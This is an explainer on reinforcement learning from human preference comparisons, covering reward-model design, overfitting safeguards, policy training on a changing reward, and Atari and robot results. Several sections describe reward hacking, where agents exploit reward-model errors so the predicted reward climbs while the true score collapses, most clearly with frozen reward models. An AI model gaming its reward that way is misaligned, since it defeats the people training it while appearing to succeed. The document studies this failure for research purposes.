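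Reinforcement learning algorithms are sensitive to the scale of the reward. For example, the bonus for varied actions has a fixed size, so it would count for half as much if the rewards doubled. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted and rescaled the reward model's output to have an average of zero and a constant standard deviation (a measure of spread), which they set at 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. This let them keep the algorithm settings that already worked with the true reward, instead of adjusting the learning rate and the bonus. Ibarz and colleagues also used 0.05, which they chose by experiment, and recomputed the adjustment every 100,000 agent steps. They describe the adjustment as important for stable training.

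Setting the average reward to zero also chooses the constant added to the reward. This would be a bad choice if episodes could end early, because an agent doing worse than average could increase its total reward by dying.

Mistakes at this stage are hard to find. Rahtz (2018), in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, describes rebuilding the 2017 method as a side project. His agents failed to train for a couple of months because of errors in how he normalised the rewards and the pixel data, even though the reward model predicted comparisons well throughout. He found the problem almost by accident, when he looked closely at the rewards.

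### The networks

The reward model for the simulated robots is a small network with two layers of 64 units each. It takes the robot's measurements and action as input and outputs one number. For the Hopper, it has roughly 5,000 weights. Christiano and colleagues point out that the true rewards in these tasks are simple quadratic functions of the measurements, so a simpler model would have been enough. They used a network so that the same design could also learn rewards without such a simple form, such as the one for a backflip.

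The Atari reward model takes the last four frames as input, because a single frame doesn't show which way anything is moving. Each frame is shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Four convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image to detect local patterns, feed a layer of 64 units and then a single output. Each convolutional layer has 16 filters, which are 7, 5, 3 and 3 pixels wide in successive layers. The policy takes the same four frames as input but uses a separate network.

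Ibarz and colleagues reused this design and tried several ways to improve it. Giving the reward model the agent's action as well as the screen did not help. Sharing weights between the policy and the reward model made training unstable, even though both have to learn to process the same game images, and so did copying weights from one to the other. Starting from layers pretrained to recognise photographs slightly improved results in a few games.

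### Guarding against overfitting

The Atari network has more than 60,000 weights and learns from at most 5,500 labels. Christiano and colleagues report that it typically processed one label for every ten steps the agent took, or about 900 passes per label over 50 million steps. Such a network can overfit, meaning that it memorises the labels without learning anything that applies to new clips. The team used several methods to prevent this.

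The researchers averaged the outputs of three reward networks to dilute errors peculiar to any one of them. They trained each network on a sample of the labels drawn with replacement, so some labels appeared several times and others not at all. They normalised each network's output before averaging, since otherwise a network with a larger scale would have dominated the result.

For each network, the researchers held out a fraction 1/e of the data, about 37 per cent, to check its predictions on labels it had not trained on. Drawing with replacement misses the same share of labels on average, which is presumably why they chose it.

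A second safeguard was L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights and so favours simpler functions. The software used the held-out labels to adjust the strength of this penalty. It increased the penalty if the loss on the held-out labels rose above 1.5 times the loss on the training labels, and reduced it if the loss fell below 1.1 times. A small gap between the two losses is expected, and having no gap suggests that the penalty is so strong that the network is learning too little.

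For Atari, the researchers also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the signals in each convolutional layer during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them. The reward model processes both clips of a pair with the same weights, but Rahtz realised that his code was switching off different signals for each clip. Correcting this "completely broke training", although the network's accuracy on comparisons looked exactly the same.

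Finally, the Atari reward model trained only on the most recent 3,000 labels, so that old labels didn't outweigh new ones, which show the agent's latest behaviour. By the end of a run of 5,500 labels, the model had stopped training on the first 2,500, including all 500 comparisons of random play. On the declining schedule, those labels came from roughly the first seven or eight million of the 50 million steps. Without them, the model may no longer predict low reward for the bad early behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues kept every label. They also added random noise to the input images and a penalty on the square of each predicted reward as safeguards.

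### Removing the safeguards

Christiano and colleagues tested two of these choices with synthetic labels, using 700 on the robot tasks and 5,500 on Atari. In one test they trained a single network instead of three, and in the other they removed the L2 penalty and used only dropout. They plotted the learning curves for both tests but did not discuss them, focusing instead on the larger effects of collecting all the labels at the start, using single frames and predicting scores. They say the choices helped in early experiments, which are the main evidence for them.

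In the single-network test, the software also had to pick pairs at random, because without an ensemble there is no disagreement to measure. If the agent did worse, the cause could have been either the less reliable reward or the less informative labels.

Later results suggest that the ensemble is useful but not essential. Ibarz and colleagues managed without one on Atari, but they also changed the reinforcement learning algorithm, so the effect of dropping the ensemble is unclear. On robot tasks, *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that its method worked about equally well with three, five or seven networks. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested whether averaging helps a standard reward model identify which steps made a clip preferred. Averaging 5 or 20 networks that differed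 only in their random starting weights still gave worse results than a method designed for that problem. Ensembles remain common. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) used a four-network ensemble for its simulated robots, citing best practice and its own preliminary tests, and saved computing time by having the members share most of one network.

### How well the model fitted

The NIPS reviewer who raised the question of value also asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one. An agent's score can't show this, because a poor score could be caused by either the reward model or the policy. Ibarz and colleagues examined the reward model directly in two ways.

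They first compared the reward model's loss with the lowest possible loss. Each tie has a loss of at least 0.693, while a clear choice can have a loss of almost zero, so the minimum average depends on the share of ties. If half the labels are ties, it is about 0.35. The model's loss was fairly close to the minimum in BeamRider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, 50 to 100 per cent above it in Hero, Qbert and Seaquest, and more than four times the minimum in Enduro.

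These figures are a poor guide to which reward models were good. Enduro's points depend on the car's speed, so two nearly identical clips can differ by one point, and the oracle still labels one as better. The model failed to learn these small differences but did learn the important events, such as crashes. Its predictions correlated strongly with the score, and the agent played well. Conversely, a low loss is weak evidence of a good model in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which award points so rarely that many pairs are ties. If 90 per cent of the labels were ties, a model that had learned nothing and rated every clip the same would have a loss only 11 per cent above the minimum.

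In the second, more informative check, the researchers took the reward model and policy from a successful run, let the policy play, and plotted predicted reward against true reward, summing each over segments of 25 steps and of 1,000 steps. The predicted reward has an arbitrary scale and constant offset, so a perfect model would put all the points on a straight line of any slope and height.

With the oracle's labels, the plotted points generally lay close to a line, and closer over 1,000 steps than over 25. In Qbert, the model even distinguished between the agent colouring one tile and colouring two in one short stretch. The reward was harder to learn in games that rarely award points, because fewer labels were informative.

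This check somewhat overstates how well the method works. The researchers chose the most successful run for each game, and these agents had also learned from human demonstrations. The test stretches came from the trained policy's own play, which the later labels covered best, so the fit may be worse on behaviour the policy has not tried.

If the model gives its reward a second too early, a 25-step stretch can contain the predicted reward without the points, while a 1,000-step stretch usually contains both. But the policy trains on the reward at each step, so it can learn to repeat the moment just before the points arrive without scoring them. Ibarz and colleagues concluded that the looser fit over short stretches left the reward model open to exploitation in games where the policy can collect badly timed rewards this way.

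## Training the policy while the reward is still changing

Reinforcement learning algorithms normally assume that the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward. Here the reward model keeps changing, so a movement that earns the Hopper a high reward early in training may earn a low one an hour later. In principle, any reinforcement learning algorithm that suits the task can train on the reward model's output, but Christiano and colleagues chose algorithms that are robust to changes in the reward.

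### Learning only from fresh experience

For Atari, they used advantage actor-critic (A2C). It trains a policy, the "actor", alongside a "critic", a network that estimates how much discounted reward the agent will collect from its current situation onwards. Sixteen copies of the game run in parallel. Every five steps, the algorithm works out how much better or worse each copy did than the critic expected:

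advantage = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + γ⁴r₄ + γ⁵V(o₅) − V(o₀),

where r₀ to r₄ are rewards from the reward model and V is the critic's estimate. If the critic expected 0.30 and the rewards plus the new estimate come to 0.42, the advantage is 0.12, and the algorithm makes the action that began the stretch more probable. A negative advantage makes it less probable. The algorithm then throws away the 80 steps from the sixteen copies and collects 80 new ones with the updated policy.

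A2C is a policy gradient method, so it directly adjusts the action probabilities to increase the reward. It discards experience after each update. This is wasteful when the reward is fixed, but when the reward is changing, it ensures that every update uses rewards computed by the latest reward model. Only the critic's estimates still reflect earlier rewards, and they adjust as new rewards arrive. Christiano and colleagues justified the choice of A2C by noting that policy gradient methods had already worked in a 2016 imitation learning method by Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon, where the reward also changes during training. They did not report comparing it with another kind of learner.

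For the simulated robots, the paper used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), another policy gradient method. One large update based on noisy data can ruin a policy, so TRPO limits how much each update can change the action probabilities, measured by the KL divergence between the old and new policies. This resembles the KL penalty in language model training, but TRPO compares the policy only with its own previous version, so over thousands of small updates the policy can still move far from where it started.

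Neither learner had a term that kept the policy close to human behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues used such a term, which favoured the demonstrator's actions, but only for agents trained on demonstrations.

### Keeping the agent exploring

Both learning algorithms in the 2017 paper include an entropy bonus that rewards the agent for varying its actions. The entropy of a policy is −Σ p log p, summed over all actions, where p is the probability of each. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action, and with 18 joystick actions it reaches its maximum of ln 18, about 2.9, when the agent chooses uniformly at random. The Atari experiments multiply the entropy by 0.01, so the bonus adds at most 0.029 per step. The predicted reward has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the bonus can affect choices between actions of similar value but won't outweigh a large, consistent difference.

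On the robots, the researchers changed only one setting of the learning algorithm, the entropy bonus. TRPO normally relies on the trust region to keep the agent exploring, since a policy that changes slowly also loses its randomness slowly. That may be enough when the reward is fixed, but if the reward changes after the policy has become nearly deterministic, the agent no longer tries the actions that the new reward would favour. The researchers therefore added a bonus of 0.01 times the entropy on every robot task except Swimmer, where they used 0.001.

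The risk of settling too early is also why the Atari reward model was trained before the policy. Otherwise, the policy could have settled on some pointless behaviour while maximising an untrained network's arbitrary outputs. The evaluator would then mostly have compared clips of that behaviour, and the reward model would have learned little about anything better.

Early mistakes of this kind can last in language models trained with *iterated RLHF*, which repeatedly retrains the reward model on new feedback and then optimises the policy again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that restarting each round from the original model was a robust choice, while policies started from other points often failed to recover from early exploitation of the reward model. The Atari and robot agents continued from their current policy throughout. Restarting them would have meant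 learning the whole task again from random behaviour.

### Reusing old experience

Ibarz and colleagues wanted to use demonstrations, and the algorithm they chose for this extends the deep Q-network (DQN). DQN has no separate policy network. It learns a value Q(o, a) for each action a the agent could take after observing o, which estimates the discounted reward that will follow. The agent takes the action with the highest value, apart from a share of random actions that falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent over the first 100,000 steps. In its simplest form, training moves each estimate towards

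r + γ max Q(o′, a′),

where r is the reward for the step, o′ is the next observation and the maximum is over the next actions a′.

DQN reuses old experience. The 2018 version stored the agent's last million steps in a replay buffer and trained on a batch of 32 of them after every four new steps, so it replayed each step about eight times on average. This works well when the reward is fixed, but the 2018 reward model changed after every 100,000 agent steps, so the buffer held experience collected under about ten versions of it. If the software had stored the reward with each step, a single batch could have mixed rewards from all ten.

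The team solved this by leaving rewards out of the buffer. It holds only what the agent saw, what it did and what it saw next, and the current reward model computes the rewards each time the learner draws a batch. An old clip of the submarine exploding therefore gets the current model's reward for an explosion. Researchers still do much the same. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026), which trains a DQN agent on preferences from a language model, recomputes every stored reward whenever its reward model changes.

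Recomputing r doesn't remove all traces of old rewards, because the second term of the target comes from the Q-network, which learned from them. The 2018 set-up helped by keeping the reward model fixed during each 100,000-step stretch, whereas in 2017 it changed while the agent was playing. Every 8,000 steps, or about twelve times per stretch, the learner also refreshed the copy of the Q-network it used to compute the targets, so new rewards had some time to spread through the estimates before the reward model changed again.

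Ibarz and colleagues concluded that two very different algorithms could learn from comparisons about equally well, although the scores in individual games differed widely. A changing reward therefore doesn't rule out learners that depend on stored experience, but that experience needs to be handled with care.

### How training finds the reward model's errors

A learning algorithm that tolerates a changing reward can still learn the wrong behavior. At any point in training, the reward model has human labels only for the kinds of clips the agent has already produced. Its predictions are roughly right for similar situations, but for others they may be much too high or much too low because no human feedback has corrected them.

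As the policy changes, the agent starts reaching some of these situations. If the predicted reward there is too high, the algorithm makes the actions that led there more probable, so the agent returns more often, tries variations, and keeps whichever has the highest predicted reward. If the prediction is too low, the agent collects little reward and goes elsewhere. Even if overestimates and underestimates are equally common at first, training therefore steers the agent towards the overestimates.

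The effect can be large even when the model is right on average. Suppose the agent can reach 1,000 unfamiliar situations that are all equally good, and the model's errors on them follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The situation the model rates highest will typically be overrated by about 3.2. A policy that finds it will earn a high predicted reward for reaching a situation no better than the rest.

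In reward hacking, the agent exploits errors in the reward model to raise its predicted reward without doing the task. While evaluators are still labelling, some of this behaviour will appear in the clips they compare, they will prefer the alternatives, and its predicted reward will fall. This correction ends when labelling stops. Leike and colleagues reported this weakness when they ended the feedback early in training.

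### Labels only from the start

Christiano and colleagues tested how much online labels matter, meaning comparisons collected throughout training on the agent's current behaviour. In one set of runs, they collected all the labels from the synthetic oracle at the beginning. They averaged five runs on each robot task and three on each Atari game. Agents trained this way did poorly.

In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, because it had no reason to try. The agent and its opponent returned the ball indefinitely, repeating the same sequence of movements. This scores better than losing every point, and a viewer who saw only a second or two might think the agent was playing well.

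"Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" explains that the agent visits different situations as it improves, so a reward model trained on early clips captures only part of the true reward. In Pong, for example, an untrained player loses many points and wins very few, so the early comparisons probably show clearly that missing the ball is bad but give little evidence that beating the opponent is good. An agent that keeps a volley going avoids everything the model learned to penalise, without winning a point.

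The researchers concluded that, in general, people need to give feedback during training, not all at once beforehand. Their test doesn't quite establish this, because the labels both stopped arriving and came from clips of poor play, which contain little information about good play.

Later work suggests that a fixed set of labels can be enough if the algorithm guards against this. *OPRIDE* (2026) trains agents on recorded experience and a fixed set of comparisons. Its tests included five Atari games with 15 human evaluators, all experienced players. It reports better results than competing methods in all five games, and attributes this partly to a rule that adjusts the discount factor to limit overoptimisation, which noisy human labels make worse.

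### Freezing a successful reward model

Ibarz and colleagues ran an experiment that avoided the problem of uninformative early labels. For each of their nine games, they took the reward model from the best run with the full 6,800 labels, which covered clips from the start of the agent's training to the end. They then froze this model and trained a new agent on its rewards for 50 million steps.

The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agents trained with online labels, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Learning should have been easier for the new agent, because it had the finished reward model from the start, while the first agent had to learn from one that was still improving.

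The researchers plotted the predicted reward and the game score over training for one run in each of these three games. The predicted reward climbed while the score collapsed, because the agents had discovered behaviour that the reward model overrated and were exploiting it more and more. Someone who could see only the predicted reward would have thought that training was going well.

These were also the three games the team had added because they are hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where points are rare, the reward model has to fill in the long stretches of play between the few events that matter. An agent can exploit errors there, such as the badly timed rewards the team found when checking the model's fit. In the other six games, a new agent trained on the frozen model did about or nearly as well as one trained with online labels.

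A frozen reward model therefore doesn't always fail. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports the same mixed results in other environments, using a reward model trained on observed rewards rather than human comparisons. Freezing the model while the policy kept training worked where the model had already captured the true reward, but where it hadn't, as in a small test task called Absent Supervisor, the agent hacked the reward and its performance collapsed.

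### How far online labels prevent reward hacking

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. They took this to suggest that online human feedback effectively prevents it in Atari games. They argue that an exploit can't last because evaluators can mark it down as soon as it makes up a significant part of the agent's behaviour.

How soon that happens depends on the labelling rate. Near the end of a run, the full schedule supplies about five new comparisons for every 100,000 agent steps, and the software picks the clips at random. If the exploit fills a tenth of the agent's play, about one in five pairs will contain a clip of it, so the reward model gets roughly one relevant comparison per 100,000 steps. If it fills half the agent's play, it appears in three pairs out of four. Human evaluators labelled new clips only about every 1.2 million steps,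 so an exploit could also go uncorrected for that long.

Temporary reward hacking still occurred with online labels. In some runs, the score fell for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the team added mistakes to the labels. These drops are consistent with the claim that online labels prevent *persistent* hacking, but they matter when deciding when to stop training. The researchers could compare the predicted reward with the game score. On a task without a score, a person would have to notice the drop by watching the agent.

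Later tests have also found online learning unstable, and Rahtz ran into instability in his independent reproduction. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, compared several methods, including a version of the 2017 method with an ensemble and online labels. They used tasks prone to reward hacking, such as controlling motorway traffic and setting lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic. With enough comparisons, the 2017 version and the other alternatives could match the team's own method, but their performance oscillated or got worse as more labels arrived. The researchers attribute this to small changes in the reward causing large changes in what the policy does. They were promoting a competing method, so the comparison isn't neutral, but the explanation applies to any learner that follows a changing reward.

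The demonstrations may have contributed to the good results in the 2018 experiments. Most of those agents trained with the term that favoured the demonstrator's actions. When the team phased it out during training, performance fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, even though new labels kept coming in. The team doesn't say whether those agents were exploiting the reward model or had lost the guidance of the demonstrations.

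Online labels also help only if they are right. The 2026 experiment on frozen models needed a frozen reward model because the observed reward contained a bonus for hacking, and a model that kept learning from it would have learned the bonus too. Most of the evidence from Atari comes from the synthetic oracle, which always labels by the true score. A person can approve of behaviour that only looks right, and more labels from that person won't correct the mistake.

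### Training a new agent on a learned reward

The agent that trains alongside the reward model has an advantage over later agents, because the labels cover its own behaviour at every stage of training. Its success therefore doesn't show that the reward model describes the task. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) examined this problem in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They call the original agent the sampler, because its behaviour supplies the clips, and a new agent trained on the frozen reward a relearner.

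Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips. A program labelled the comparisons according to the true reward, with realistic random errors. The team varied how much the sampler practised during reward learning, from 1 million to 8 million steps, but kept the number of comparisons the same. They did ten runs at each setting and trained five relearners on each resulting reward, for 50 relearners per setting.

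Samplers that trained more performed better, but new agents (relearners) trained on their reward models performed worse. Choosing the reward model whose sampler performed best would therefore have meant choosing the worst one for training a new agent.

The clips may explain this. With 8 million steps, the sampler quickly learned to run well, so most comparisons were between two clips of good running. With 1 million steps, the clips ranged from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suspect that a model trained on the 8-million-step data learns to rank good runners but not how to get from falling over to running. A relearner starts with random movements, for which that model has the least evidence.

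If they are right, the 2017 Atari reward model had a similar weakness, because by the end of a run it no longer trained on comparisons of random play, which is how a new agent would start. But this can't fully explain failures on Atari, because Ibarz and colleagues kept all their labels and new agents still failed in three games.

McKinney and colleagues identified a second cause in a 20-by-20 grid divided by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earns reward for staying in one half, so the sampler rarely visits the other half and the labels carry little information about it. A single reward network sometimes gave a cell in that half a higher reward than it gave any cell it had good data on. Some relearners did substantially better than their samplers, but almost as many did substantially worse, earning close to no reward. When the team averaged five networks, which diluted these spurious rewards,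 every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers did about equally well with one network or five, so testing only the sampler would not have revealed the ensemble's benefit.

Neither result holds in every setting. In a simpler 10-by-10 grid, more practice for the sampler did not significantly harm relearners. The paper suggests that an agent in such a small world either finds the best policy or fails completely, which leaves little room for gradual decline. It also warns that remedies from small experiments may not work on larger tasks. HalfCheetah's true reward is almost linear in the robot's measurements, so the failures there happened on a reward that should be easy to learn.

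McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose reward can train only one agent isn't really learning a reward function. At most, it learns a policy, with the reward model as an aid. That may be enough for a user who only needs the original agent to do the task and can discard the reward model. It is a limitation for anyone who wants to train a better agent on the same reward later, with a stronger algorithm or a different network.

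Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 and got better results. Their method starts with a human-written reward function and uses comparisons to learn a correction, mainly where the written reward is too generous. They froze the corrected rewards and trained new agents with three random seeds. The new agents came close to the best possible performance in the traffic and pandemic simulations and in a task where the agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes.

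This shows that retraining can work, but it only partly contradicts the 2023 findings. The written reward already captured much of the task, including in situations that no comparison covered, whereas the 2017 reward model had to learn everything from labels. When the researchers started from a random network instead of a written reward, their method did not reach near-optimal performance on the only task where they tried this. Training the new agents for much longer improved results in the pandemic simulation but eventually worsened them on the insulin task. The researchers recommend training a new policy for as many steps as the policies that trained while the reward was being corrected.

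## Checking the agents against the true score

An agent trained alongside a reward model should at least have learned the task, whatever happens to the reward model afterwards. Christiano and colleagues checked this on fifteen standard tasks, eight with simulated robots and seven on Atari, using the true score they had hidden from the agents. They also trained agents on three behaviours that have no score, and judged the results from video.

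### Three ways to train the same agent

On each standard task, the team trained the same kind of agent in three ways. In some runs a person compared the clips, in others the synthetic oracle did, and in the rest the agent used ordinary reinforcement learning, receiving the true reward at every step instead of a learned one.

Comparing the three agents separates the possible causes of a poor result. The oracle makes no mistakes, so if its agent does worse than the ordinary one, the loss comes from the method, which has at most a few thousand answers to learn from. If the agent trained on human labels does worse than the oracle's, the cause is the people, who make mistakes, disagree with each other or have a different idea of good play.

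The team aimed to do nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with far less information about the reward. They also thought human feedback might sometimes work better than the true reward, because people can approve of a useful step towards a goal before the agent reaches it. Researchers call a reward that gives such early credit a *shaped* reward.

The true score is a slightly unfair measure of the runs trained on human feedback, since the contractors followed written rules that didn't always match the game's scoring. In Breakout, the rules listed both hitting the ball with the paddle and breaking blocks, but only breaking blocks earns points. An agent could satisfy its evaluator by hitting the ball well and still score poorly.

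### Eight robot tasks

Five of the robots have to travel: the Hopper, the two-legged Walker, the Swimmer, the Cheetah and the four-legged Ant. Reacher moves an arm to a target, and two more tasks involve balancing one or two poles on a cart. The team collected 700 human labels for each task and compared the results with oracle runs that used 350, 700 or 1,400 labels.

With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched the average performance of ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, but their training was less stable and varied more from run to run.

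Agents trained with 1,400 oracle labels did slightly better than agents trained with the true reward. A NIPS reviewer called results like this "highly unexpected" and asked for a more rigorous analysis. The reviewer argued that because the oracle's answers are computed from the true reward, learning from them should be strictly worse than learning from the reward itself.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped than the true reward, because the method rewards any behaviour that usually precedes high reward. This is plausible because a label affects every step in a clip equally. Suppose the Hopper crouches before each long jump. The true reward for crouching is low because the body barely moves forward. But clips that contain a crouch usually contain the jump as well, so the model learns to reward both, and the agent gets credit for the crouch immediately.

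The reviewer was right that comparisons can't contain more information than the reward they come from. But ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't find the best possible behaviour in a limited number of steps, so a less informative reward can still produce a better agent if it is easier to learn from. The reviewer had seen a version of this explanation and found it unsatisfying, and the experiments don't settle it. The agents that learned from comparisons also had the extra entropy bonus, which could have helped them explore. A run of the ordinary learner with the same bonus would have separated the two explanations, but the team reports none.

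Human labels ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient, depending on the task. In the worst case, the agent learned about as much from 700 human labels as from 350 oracle labels.

The Ant was an exception. It learned significantly better from people because of the written rule about standing upright. The true reward already included a similar bonus, but it was less useful. The result shows that a person can pass on a good idea about how to learn a task, though here the idea came from experts who knew the task well.

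### Seven Atari games

For Atari, Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 human labels per game. They write in one sentence that the oracle runs used 350, 700 and 1,400 labels, but this is almost certainly a slip, since those are the numbers from the robot tasks. Their results describe runs with 3,300 oracle labels, and their later tests used 5,500.

Learning from comparisons was harder in the Atari games than on the simulated robots. The table shows how the agents did in each game. The team discusses human labels in Qbert and Enduro separately and describes the pattern in "most of the games" together, so the other five games have the same entry.

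| Game | Oracle labels, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning | Human labels, compared with oracle labels |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | Matched it or came close with 3,300 labels | Similar or slightly worse |
| Pong | Matched it or came close with 3,300 labels | Similar or slightly worse |
| Seaquest | Came near its level eventually, but learned more slowly | Similar or slightly worse |
| Qbert | Came near its level eventually, but learned more slowly | Much worse: never beat the first level |
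| SpaceInvaders | Never matched it, but often passed the first level | Similar or slightly worse |
| Breakout | Never matched it, but improved substantially | Similar or slightly worse |
| Enduro | Both had difficulty learning | Better than the oracle and better than ordinary reinforcement learning |

An agent trained on 5,500 human labels often did about as well as one trained on 3,300 oracle labels, which is 40 per cent fewer. By this measure a human label was worth about 0.6 of an oracle label, within the range found on the robots. The team says the gap may be due to mistakes, inconsistency between contractors who labelled the same run, or uneven labelling rates.

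A rough calculation suggests that mistakes alone could explain much of the gap. If either clip is equally likely to be better and a label is wrong with probability p, the label carries

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a perfect label. This is 0.71 at a mistake rate of 5 per cent and 0.53 at 10 per cent. Ibarz and colleagues measured rates of 5 to 10 per cent, so the observed 0.6 falls between the two. However, when they added mistakes at those rates to the oracle's labels, most games were only slightly affected. The calculation may therefore overstate the cost of mistakes, and the other two reasons may matter more.

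In Enduro, an agent steering at random rarely overtakes other cars, so ordinary reinforcement learning gets little reward to learn from. Training with the oracle has the same problem because the oracle copies that reward. The human evaluators tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, so the agent could improve before it passed a single car. This was the clearest case of people providing a better-shaped reward than the game's own score.

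### Two accounts of Breakout and Qbert

In DeepMind's blog post, Leike and two colleagues wrote that the system "failed to work at all" in Qbert and Breakout. All three also co-wrote the paper, which describes the results in both games more favourably.

For Qbert, the two accounts seem to describe different runs. The agent trained on human labels failed to beat the first level, which fits the blog post. The agent trained on the oracle's labels eventually came close to matching ordinary reinforcement learning, so the method could learn the game when the labels were accurate. The team suggested that short clips of Qbert may confuse people, which would explain the difference between the two agents.

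The Breakout results are harder to reconcile. Christiano and colleagues report that the oracle's agent scored 20, or 50 with enough labels. Ibarz and colleagues list 20 for both 3,300 and 5,500 labels, so the 50 probably came from a run with more labels or from a temporary peak. The expert game tester whose play Ibarz and colleagues used as demonstrations averaged 38 points. An agent that scores 20 gets about half as many points as the tester, so it did not fail completely. It still falls well short of ordinary reinforcement learning, which may be the standard used in the blog post.

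The blog post also calls the Enduro agent "superhuman". The paper reports that the agent did better than A3C and about as well as DQN, two other learning algorithms, but doesn't compare it with human players.

### How much depends on the learner

Ibarz and colleagues repeated six of the seven games without demonstrations, using DQN as the learning algorithm and leaving out SpaceInvaders because they had no demonstrations for it. They compared their scores with those of the 2017 agents, whose learner they call A3C (A2C is its synchronous form). They don't state whether the 2017 scores came from human or oracle labels, but the scores they list for Enduro (0) and Qbert (13,000) match only the oracle runs.

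| Game | A3C, 3,300 labels | A3C, 5,500 labels | DQN, 3,400 labels | DQN, 6,800 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Qbert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 |

In Enduro and BeamRider, changing the learner made far more difference than changing the number of labels. Switching learners raised the Enduro score from zero to 1,600, and in BeamRider the DQN agent scored less than half as much as the A3C agent. Doubling the labels for DQN lowered its score in BeamRider and Qbert, but that could be chance. Reinforcement learning results vary a lot between runs, so small differences in this table shouldn't count for much.

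Ibarz and colleagues attribute the differences from the 2017 results to the learner, but they also dropped the ensemble, kept every label and chose pairs at random, among other changes. The learner is the likely cause in Enduro, because A3C also struggled there with the true reward. The evidence is weaker for BeamRider.

In Enduro, the oracle's labels were enough for DQN to learn to overtake, so the human labels in 2017 seem to have succeeded by making up for a learner that explored poorly. They might have helped less with a learner that explored better.

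We can blame the labels for a poor score from comparisons only if the same learner does well when trained on the true reward. The 2017 experiments included that check for every task. Ibarz and colleagues did it only for agents that had demonstrations, so it isn't clear how much DQN itself contributed to the low BeamRider score.

Matching ordinary reinforcement learning is also a bigger achievement in some games than in others. In Pong, a score of 20 is one point below the maximum, and the expert tester lost by 8 points on average. In Seaquest, the oracle's agent came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with about 1,200 points, while the same tester averaged more than 74,000. The random agent that Bellemare's group tested in 2012 scored 108, so the oracle's agent and the ordinary one had both learned something, but only a small part of the game.

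The sources also disagree about what the Seaquest agents learned. OpenAI displayed each agent's prediction of human approval as a moving bar beside the game, and concluded that the Seaquest agent had learned to value oxygen. Ibarz and colleagues found that their agents never learned to come up for air in any of their set-ups. Both may be true, since a reward model can predict that evaluators will approve of a fuller air tank without the policy learning to refill it. The 2017 agent may also have been better at surfacing for air.

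The standard Atari settings that Christiano and colleagues list clip each reward to between −1 and 1, so the baseline learner got the same reward for large and small prizes, although the team measured it on the full score. It may have had an advantage, though, if it was the only agent that received a signal when it lost a life. Later algorithms have done much better on these games and would be a harder comparison.

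### One run for each human result

The oracle and ordinary results are averages of five runs on each robot task and three on each Atari game. Each human result comes from a single run, because every extra run would have needed new labels.

Single runs in reinforcement learning can be misleading. While reproducing the 2017 method, Rahtz trained an agent to move a dot to the centre of a square, and it appeared to work. When he repeated the same run three times, it worked only once. Even if a method succeeds one time in three, three runs will all fail about 30 per cent of the time. The failure in Qbert and the slightly lower scores that human labels produced elsewhere could therefore have been bad luck, and the good result on the Ant could have been a lucky run.

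Luck in a single run might explain any one of the fifteen human results. But agents trained on human labels scored close to those trained on the oracle's labels on most of the tasks, and chance is unlikely to produce that pattern. The results are reasonable evidence that people can replace the oracle on tasks like these, but weak evidence of how much worse human labels are or which tasks suit them.

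One of the authors also labeled Reacher and Cheetah because the team ran out of time. Contractors labeled the other six robot tasks and the Atari games. An author knows what the algorithm needs and wants it to work. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues note in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that researchers who label data for their own model may have a stronger motive to do it well than paid workers, whose motives are mainly financial.

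Researchers and contractors can also disagree about the right answer. Kaufmann and colleagues cite later language experiments by Ziegler's group, in which the researchers agreed with hired labellers on only 38 per cent of sentiment comparisons and 46 per cent of summaries. The researchers agreed with each other only 60 per cent of the time on a small subset of the tasks. Judging whether a Cheetah runs quickly to the right is much easier than judging a summary, so the author's labels for the robots probably resembled a contractor's, though the team didn't test this.

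### Three behaviours with no score

To test the method on tasks with no reward function, the researchers wrote a goal in plain language, trained an agent by comparing clips with that goal in mind, and published videos of the result. They used the same settings as on the standard tasks, so they didn't tune the method to each new behaviour.

| Behaviour | Labels | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
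| Hopper doing backflips | 900, in under an hour | Flips consistently, lands upright and repeats |
| Half-Cheetah moving forward on one leg | 800, in under an hour | Moves forward while standing on one leg |
| Enduro car staying level with other cars | About 1,300 | Stays almost exactly level for a substantial part of the episode, but gets confused when the background changes |

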